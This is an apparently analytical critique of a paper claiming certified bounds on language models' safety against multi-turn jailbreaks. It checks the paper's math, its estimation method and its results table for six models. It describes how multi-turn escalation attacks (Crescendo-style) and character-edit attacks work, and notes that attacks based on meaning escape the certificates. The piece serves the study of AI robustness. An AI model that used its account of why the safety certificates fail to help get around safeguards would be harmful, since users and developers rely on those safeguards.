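These numbers are inconsistent. Every safe state belongs to some mode, and from there the next state is safe with probability at least 98%. So p, the lowest such probability over all safe states, is also at least 98%. The simple bound p^20 is then at least 67%, far above 24%. In its simulations, the paper also assumes 98% safety within a mode but a lower safety per turn, this time 95%. It reports that modes improve the bound by a factor of 3.4 over 50 turns with one transition.

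Under the formal definitions in the paper's appendix, p can be lower than in-mode safety, but the figure of 24% still doesn't follow. Each mode has a set of admissible messages. In-mode safety considers only those, while p considers every message the attacker may send. Suppose inadmissible messages always lead to a different mode and are safe only 70% of the time. In-mode safety could then be 98%, but p would be at most 70%. The attacker could send an inadmissible message in every turn, so the bound for 20 turns would fall to 0.7^20, or less than 0.1%. The figure of 24% requires a limit of three transitions, which the definition of possible routes doesn't include.

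Modes can still help if a conversation starts in an unusually safe one. Suppose the first mode's in-mode safety is 98% for every permitted message. The conversation then stays safe and within that mode for 20 turns with probability at least 0.98^20, or about 67%. This bound doesn't depend on transition safety or on how dangerous the other modes are.

### Does keeping a safety margin help?

The second property concerns the safety margin, the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one. A system has (α, β)-safety persistence if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. The k-turn robustness is then at least β^k, which Liu and colleagues present as an improvement on p^k whenever β is greater than p.

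But β can never be greater than p. Staying safe and keeping most of the margin can't be more likely than just staying safe, and both probabilities are worst cases over the same states and attackers. So β^k is at most p^k, and the paper's example, with β = 98% and p = 90%, is impossible. Admissible messages don't change this, since the definition of persistence doesn't mention them. In the proof about the system without memory, Liu and colleagues remark that β can't exceed p, but this is true of every system.

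If the definition were weakened to require persistence only in states whose margin is at least δ, the margin would affect the guarantee. The most dangerous states, those close to the boundary, would count towards p but not towards β, so β could be higher. If a conversation starts with a margin of 2δ and keeps at least 90% of its current margin each turn, the margin is still above δ after six turns. The bound β^k would then hold for up to seven turns, at which point it is 87% for β = 98%. Longer conversations would have no guarantee. The paper derives persistence for such states from assumptions about how far one turn can move the conversation, but its theorem requires persistence in all safe states. It also acknowledges that these assumptions often fail in practice.

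Even if the claimed values were possible, the bounds would shrink exponentially with the number of turns. With β = 98%, the guarantee halves about every 34 turns.

### Six models over ten turns

Liu and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on 150 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. In one attack, they made random edits to the characters in each turn. In the other, the conversation escalated from harmless questions to the harmful request, in the style of an attack called Crescendo. They wrote the escalating messages in advance, so this version didn't adapt to the model's replies as the original does. They judged whether each reply was safe using a list of refusal phrases and forbidden words.

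The table shows the results for ten turns. The last two columns give the share of 100 conversations in which every turn was safe.

| Model | p^10 | Reported bound | Safe under random edits | Safe under escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 8% | 40% | 30% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 8% | 13% | 49% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11% | 18% | 56% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 22% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 28% | 70% | 58% |
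| GPT-4o | 20% | 32% | 73% | 62% |

The reported bounds do not cover the worst case because of how Liu and colleagues estimated the quantities in them. In-mode safety should be the lowest probability of a safe reply over all states and messages in a mode, but they estimated it as the share of safe replies to 100 randomly edited prompts per mode. An average over random edits can be much higher than the minimum. If one permitted edit in 1,000 always made the model fail, the worst-case safety would be zero, but 100 random edits would miss that edit about 90% of the time.

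Cohen's theorem turns an average over random noise into a worst-case guarantee, but only for a system that adds the noise itself when it answers, and only after subtracting an amount that depends on the size of the attack. Liu and colleagues also call their procedure randomized smoothing, but they describe no such subtraction.

They estimated β from another 100 random pairs of states and messages per mode. For LLaMA-2, this gave β = 79% and p = 78%. By definition β cannot exceed p, but estimates from random samples can easily come out in this order. With 100 samples, the standard error of a rate near 80% is about 4 percentage points. The reported bound of 13% for ten turns corresponds to a safety of about 82% per turn, so the whole gain over p is about one standard error. Such errors grow over a conversation, since a rate of 80% per turn gives 11% after ten turns and a rate of 84% gives 17%.

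The modes don't meet the theory's requirements either. They should include every safe state, but the software formed them by clustering 500 harmless conversations and drew each boundary to include 90% of a cluster. Up to a tenth of those same conversations could therefore lie outside every mode, and conversations under attack may be quite different. Using more modes also lowered the bound, which for LLaMA-2 and five turns was 39% with two modes, 36% with four and 25% with eight.

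The reported figures are also inconsistent with the formula behind them, which combines modes and persistence. The formula equals the bound from modes alone multiplied by β once for every transition, so it can never exceed that bound. Yet for LLaMA-2, the paper reports 36% for the combination and 34% for modes alone after five turns, and 13% compared with 11% after ten.

### What the observed safety can confirm

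Observed safety was above the reported bound for every model and length, by 18 to 30 percentage points under escalation. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation of their guarantee. An attack within the limit that brought safety below the bound would have refuted the guarantee, but the absence of one is only weak evidence for it. The random edits and prewritten messages used in the tests are far from the worst attacker, and a bound that is too high could pass the same tests.

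They also cite the slow decline of safer models' bounds as evidence of persistence. GPT-4o's bound at ten turns was 58% of its bound at five, while Vicuna's was only 29%. Any constant rate per turn would produce this pattern, since doubling the number of turns squares the bound, so the ratio between the two bounds equals the five-turn bound. The five-turn bounds were 55% and 28%, very close to the two ratios.

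The share of conversations that stayed safe did not fall at a constant rate. Under random edits, LLaMA-2 stayed safe for ten turns in 49% of conversations and for 20 turns in 30%, which implies that about 61% of the conversations that were safe for the first ten turns stayed safe for the next ten. One explanation is that some requests are much easier to refuse than others, as with the tasks of mixed difficulty in the constant-hazard model.

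### Small edits and new meanings

The certificate covers only messages within a few character edits of the reference. For LLaMA-2 and five turns, the reported bound fell from 49% with three edits to 24% with seven. A spelling mistake is within this limit, but a paraphrase usually isn't. One of the changes Liu and colleagues list as permitted exceeds the limit of five edits because it deletes an eight-letter word.

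Attackers who talk a model into unsafe answers over several turns rely on what their messages mean, not how they are spelled. The paper cites a system of cooperating attack models that succeeds against leading models 96–98% of the time, which would leave those leading models safe in 2–4% of cases. This doesn't contradict GPT-4o's reported bound of 32% for ten turns, because the certificate doesn't cover such attacks.

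Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest replacing the count of edits with a measure of distance in meaning. Their framework would then need a single-turn safety bound that holds for every message within that distance. Kumar and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the next state to depend only on the current one, so it could in principle bound a whole conversation directly if the system added noise to a numerical encoding of each message. The noise would have to be large compared with the attacker's total change in meaning, yet small enough that the model could still interpret users' requests correctly.
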